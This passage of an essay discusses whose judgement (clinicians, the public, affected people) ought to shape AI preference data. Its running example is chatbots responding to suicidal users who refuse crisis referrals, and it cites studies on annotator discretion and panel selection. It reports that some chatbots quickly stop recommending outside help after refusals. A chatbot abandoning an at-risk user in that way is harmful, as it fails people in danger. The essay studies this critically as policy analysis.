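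Later projects have asked people for their own views. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who labelled according to their own opinion instead of an external rubric. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) uses requests from CoVal, OpenAI's dataset of public input on model behaviour. Such datasets are closer to evidence about a community's views than to authority, because publishing them doesn't oblige any developer to follow them. Counting every label equally can also give the most active annotators the most weight. In the five-country dataset, the median annotator completed 26 conversations, but some completed many more.

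### A user who refuses the crisis line

Suppose the sleepless user gets the number of a crisis line and answers, "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) used this line and nine similar refusals to test 17 chatbots in 2,550 scripted conversations, each opening with a disclosure of suicidal thoughts. Every chatbot recommended outside help at first. Claude Opus 5.5 then kept recommending it through an average of 0.01 refusals out of ten, and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. The team tested the models without the extra instructions and safety layers that consumer apps may add.

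California has required companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services since January 2026, but Nepal and colleagues found no law or framework that specifies what a chatbot should do when a user refuses the referral. They write that it remains unclear how persistent the chatbot should be. In all five model lines they tested in two versions, the newer version gave up sooner. Their data can't show why, so an outsider can't tell whether anyone intended the change.

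Each of Coyne's models would settle the matter differently:

- **Extension.** The company writes a policy, such as "repeat the referral once, and again if the user mentions a plan", and annotators pick the reply that fits it. An annotator who thinks a second referral is cruel has to set that view aside.
- **Evidence.** Clinicians pick the reply that they think is most likely to get the user to accept help. Nobody has tested which approach works best, so their labels are informed forecasts, and a lone dissenter could turn out to be right. The developer can separately survey people on how much repetition they would find intrusive.
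- **Authority.** A randomly drawn panel hears from clinicians and from people who have been suicidal, discusses how much pressure is acceptable and votes. The company has promised in advance to train on the result.

### The case for experts and the case for affected people

Experts know things about consequences that aren't obvious to others. Nepal and colleagues note that people with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help, so a refusal may be a sign of danger rather than a settled choice. They also point out that suicide prevention programmes for laypeople teach them to find out what is stopping a person from getting help. Only 173 of the 8,818 chatbot replies that urged outside help included a question about this.

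Clinicians are also accountable to licensing bodies, which can end their careers. This safeguard is weaker when a clinician labels anonymous replies for a company, because a user who gets a bad answer cannot trace it to her.

Affected people have knowledge of their own. Coyne cites standpoint epistemology, the view that people in a particular situation can often foresee harms that outsiders miss. For example, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *SAFE-Teen*, a safety evaluation of chatbots for adolescents, that teenagers often fear a health provider will tell their parents. To a teenager with that fear, "talk to a counsellor" may sound like a threat. On this view, affected people are another kind of expert, which is a reason to choose a panel with varied experiences, whether or not its make-up matches the population.

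A separate argument rests on consent, because a user can agree in advance to an intervention that she might reject in a crisis. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a feature that would let adult users name a trusted contact. A user who names her sister has made part of the decision herself, so no panel has to guess what she would have wanted.

The third argument concerns values. A psychiatrist may know how much a second referral reduces the risk of suicide, but her training doesn't entitle her to decide how much unwanted pressure that reduction is worth. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes AI companies' power to define appropriate behaviour for a global audience as "private, unaccountable sovereignty" and calls for regulation and public participation. Hiring experts doesn't answer this objection if the company picks them.

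However, "affected people" and "the public" are different groups. A representative sample of adults will include few people who have recently been suicidal, so the rest could outvote the people whom the matter mostly concerns. People who have never thought about the situation may also have no stable view of it, a problem that Ghafouri and colleagues describe in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*.

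If nobody decides whose judgement the data should express, the model can still take a side. According to *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), education experts are split on whether AI should offer emotional support, but GPT-5.1 consistently favours emotional responsiveness, which about half of those experts would question.

### Experts for facts, the public for values

An obvious compromise is to let experts settle the facts and the public settle the values. For a user who has refused help, let p be the probability that the user is in danger and would be helped by another referral. B is the benefit of repeating the referral to such a user, and C is the cost of pressing anyone else. Repeating it is worthwhile when

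pB > (1 − p)C, which means p > C / (B + C)

Clinicians would estimate p, and the public would weigh C against B. If the public thinks that failing a user in danger is nine times as bad as pestering one who isn't, the chatbot should repeat the referral whenever p is above 10 per cent. If the public thinks it is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 5 per cent. Two people who agree that p is 7 per cent could therefore disagree about what the chatbot should do, and more clinical knowledge wouldn't settle their dispute.

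In practice the factual half takes judgement too. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes an early trial of VERA-MH, the suicide-risk evaluation that Bentley's clinicians used to rate conversations. Clinicians in the trial gave matching ratings 48 per cent of the time on how well a chatbot had detected risk and 36 per cent of the time on whether it had responded appropriately. Detection is the more factual question, but agreement on it was still too low to call it settled. In the later study, Bentley and colleagues also asked clinicians to rate how much risk each simulated user was at. Their ratings matched the level written into the user's instructions 71.6 per cent of the time and were lower in 53 of the 59 mismatches. The simulated users may have failed to convey the danger, but a chatbot has to judge from the same text.

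Labels can mix facts with values. When a clinician calls a user "high risk", she combines an estimate of the danger with a view of how much danger calls for action. A developer who stores only that label lets the clinician set the threshold for action. Asking her for a probability would separate her estimate from the threshold, although she may struggle to give a reliable probability from a single message.

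The public's half also involves factual questions. C depends partly on whether repeated referrals drive users away. The second psychiatrist in the example believes they do, and an experiment could test this. Someone also has to decide which outcomes count, such as calls to a crisis line or whether the user felt less alone. The public panel and the clinicians would therefore have to take turns. The panel could propose weights, the clinicians could report what those weights would mean for typical users, and the panel could then revise them.

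Coyne also recommends a division of labour, with a separate process for each quality, but doesn't divide the work strictly into facts and values. The winner of the 2020 US presidential election is a matter of fact, but Coyne would give the public authority over whether a chatbot should say who won or refuse to answer, because refusing raises questions of democratic legitimacy. Coyne accepts that someone must also decide how much each quality counts when qualities conflict, and the same three models apply to that decision.

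### Annotators' discretion when principles conflict

Written principles let the public influence preference data without labelling anything, but whoever applies the principles still has to decide which takes priority when they conflict. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that people can understand and debate such principles more easily than the opaque choices of crowd workers. In Collective Constitutional AI, a variant of Anthropic's method, members of the public choose the principles and a model applies them.

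Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call this latitude "alignment discretion" and tried to measure it. They took 21 principles from the Collective Constitutional AI project and two safety datasets that people had already labelled, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. For each pair of replies, GPT-4o judged which one better followed each principle. The principles conflicted on 15 to 20 per cent of pairs. On the rest, they favoured the same reply or neither.

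When the principles agreed on which reply was better, human annotators chose the other one 28.9 per cent of the time in HH-RLHF and 14.4 per cent in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is too strong. The annotators were not given the 21 principles as instructions, and the team counted a consensus even when only one principle favoured a reply, as long as none opposed it. The consensus also depends on GPT-4o's reading of each principle, which the team acknowledges as a limitation.

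On pairs where principles conflicted, HH-RLHF's annotators most often sided with rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, and least often with being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech. They did not favour any principle every time. How a developer should regard these choices depends on the annotators' role. Under extension, an annotator who departs from the company's priorities has made a mistake. Under evidence, she may have noticed something the list leaves out, while under authority, setting the priorities is her job.

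Even annotators with full authority over the labels might have limited control over the model. Reward models trained on the human labels in HH-RLHF ranked 14 to 21 per cent of pairs of principles in the opposite order to the annotators. For language models trained with those reward models, the figure was 44 to 71 per cent. This second figure is based on the language models' choices between replies, so the replies they write themselves could reflect different priorities.

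### Who picks the panel

Whoever picks the experts can influence what they agree on. If a profession were evenly divided over how persistent a chatbot should be, five members drawn at random would all agree only about 6 per cent of the time. A company that knew members' published views could deliberately pick a unanimous panel. It could also get one by accident, for instance by recruiting from one clinic where everyone shares one of the outlooks that Jafari and colleagues described.

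The choice of replies to compare matters as much as the choice of annotators. If a developer drew random pairs from the replies that urged outside help in the study by Nepal and colleagues, only about 4 per cent of pairs would include a reply that asked what was stopping the user from seeking it. Annotators would mostly compare different ways of insisting on outside help, and would seldom see the question that suicide-prevention training recommends asking.

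Companies often set the terms of expert work. In its 2025 work on sensitive conversations, OpenAI wrote guides to ideal and undesired behaviour and had outside experts review them. More than 170 clinicians contributed to the project, some by writing ideal replies, but the headline reduction of 65 to 80 per cent was in responses that fell short of the company's own guides. Partnership on AI's *When a chatbot becomes your therapist* describes a two-day workshop on how chatbots should handle suicide and self-harm, held at OpenAI's office. Readers need to know who chose the participants and the agenda, although the venue doesn't show that OpenAI influenced the outcome.

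OpenAI also has a standing advisory panel. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduces its members and states, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." ICT&Health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* repeats Ars Technica's observation that none of the council's eight members was a suicide-prevention specialist. In January 2026 the council unanimously opposed a plan to allow erotic conversations, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*. OpenAI later delayed the feature, saying other products came first, but still planned to release it. In Coyne's terms, the council supplied evidence but had no authority. This was not responsibility laundering, because OpenAI had been open about that arrangement from the start.

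### Recorded selection rules and published dissents

Developers must select a panel, but they can publish how they did it. Mock and colleagues report that seven of their 12 clinicians came from an open advertisement with more than 100 applicants. Applicants needed a clinical licence and experience with adolescents. The study lead and a psychiatrist interviewed 19 of them, and the seven were chosen after a paid trial. The other five already had ties to the researchers through earlier collaborations. All 12 worked in the United States. Critics can see from this account how the researchers shaped the panel.

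A stricter procedure would fix the selection criteria in advance and draw panel members at random from everyone who meets them. People with opposing views would agree on the wording of the question and the answer options. Outsiders would assess the result, whereas in the Islamic ethics project the team leaders did this themselves. The developer could also have two organisations each select a panel. If both panels reached the same policy, the choice of members probably didn't determine it.

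A panel could also publish its dissents, like the divided court to which Xu and colleagues compared preference data. This would make its decision easier to challenge. For the user who refuses help, its record might read:

- **Decision (four of five):** Ask what makes calling difficult, then repeat the referral once.
- **Dissent (one of five):** Don't repeat it unless the user mentions a plan, because a second referral will end the conversation.
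- **What would change the dissenter's mind:** A trial in which users stayed after a second referral.

From the last line, the developer learns which experiment to run and when to reopen the question. Buyl and colleagues similarly call for datasets that document annotators' rationales, and for human review and updating.

A published dissent can't include the views of people who weren't invited to take part, and a company can publish it without changing anything. A panel with real authority also needs a rule about what the company must do with its decisions. If the company keeps a right to overrule the panel, it should state the grounds in advance and publish every use of that right. Otherwise the panel is only advisory. Coyne also sees a reason to leave some decisions with developers, because when a panel decides, it may be unclear who is responsible for any resulting harm. A company could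 reduce that risk by accepting liability for the panel's policy as if it had written the policy itself.
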